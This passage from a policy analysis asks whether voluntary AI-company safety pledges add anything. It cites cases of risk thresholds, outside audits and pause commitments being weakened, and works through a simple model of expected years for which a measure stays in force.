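Nine of the 20 companies in the Seoul group have published risk thresholds, but fewer have thresholds that control what they do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers call xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about release. They credit Anthropic's framework for promising third-party reviews, but elsewhere describe the company as having no independent audit. Anthropic therefore counts as having promised outside review but, as of June 2026, not as having adopted it.

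Additionality depends on how many companies already carry out the measure. If five of six companies promise outside audits but only one has had an audit, a binding pledge could still change what four of them do. An assessor could ask for the auditor's name, the dates of the work and a published report before counting a company.

### Common measures can disappear

A safety policy is much easier to undo than a wind farm, which companies rarely take down once it is built. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. All 12 policies in METR's comparison include provisions for revising them.

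Pledges to pause are the clearest example. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 policies, or 67%. By that count, a new pledge to halt development when the risk is too high would have seemed to add little. By the following summer the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Without those four, the count falls to four of the 12, or 33%. Among the six companies that signed the White House accord, the number falls from five to one. The remaining company is Nvidia, whose policy merely mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

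The fall is approximate because the four policies may still allow for a pause under some conditions, and METR may have counted some of them after the companies weakened them. But those four companies are among the largest developers, so the share of frontier computing covered by a unilateral promise to pause probably fell further than the share of companies that made one.

A binding pledge made in 2025 could therefore have been additional even though most companies already had the measure. Suppose a company that takes a measure today has a 20% chance of dropping it at the end of each year. Over the next five years, the measure would be in force for an expected 3.4 years (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41). A pledge that binds the company for all five years would add the other 1.6, about a third of the total, but would have been counted as adding nothing based on how many companies had the measure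 at the start.

This argument supports only pledges that are hard to abandon. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the index to suggest that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. The accord's four layers include no promise to pause, and a signatory would face no penalty for dropping a layer. California's legal requirement to publish a framework, by contrast, may have changed little when it took effect, since the largest American developers already had one, but it makes those frameworks harder to withdraw.
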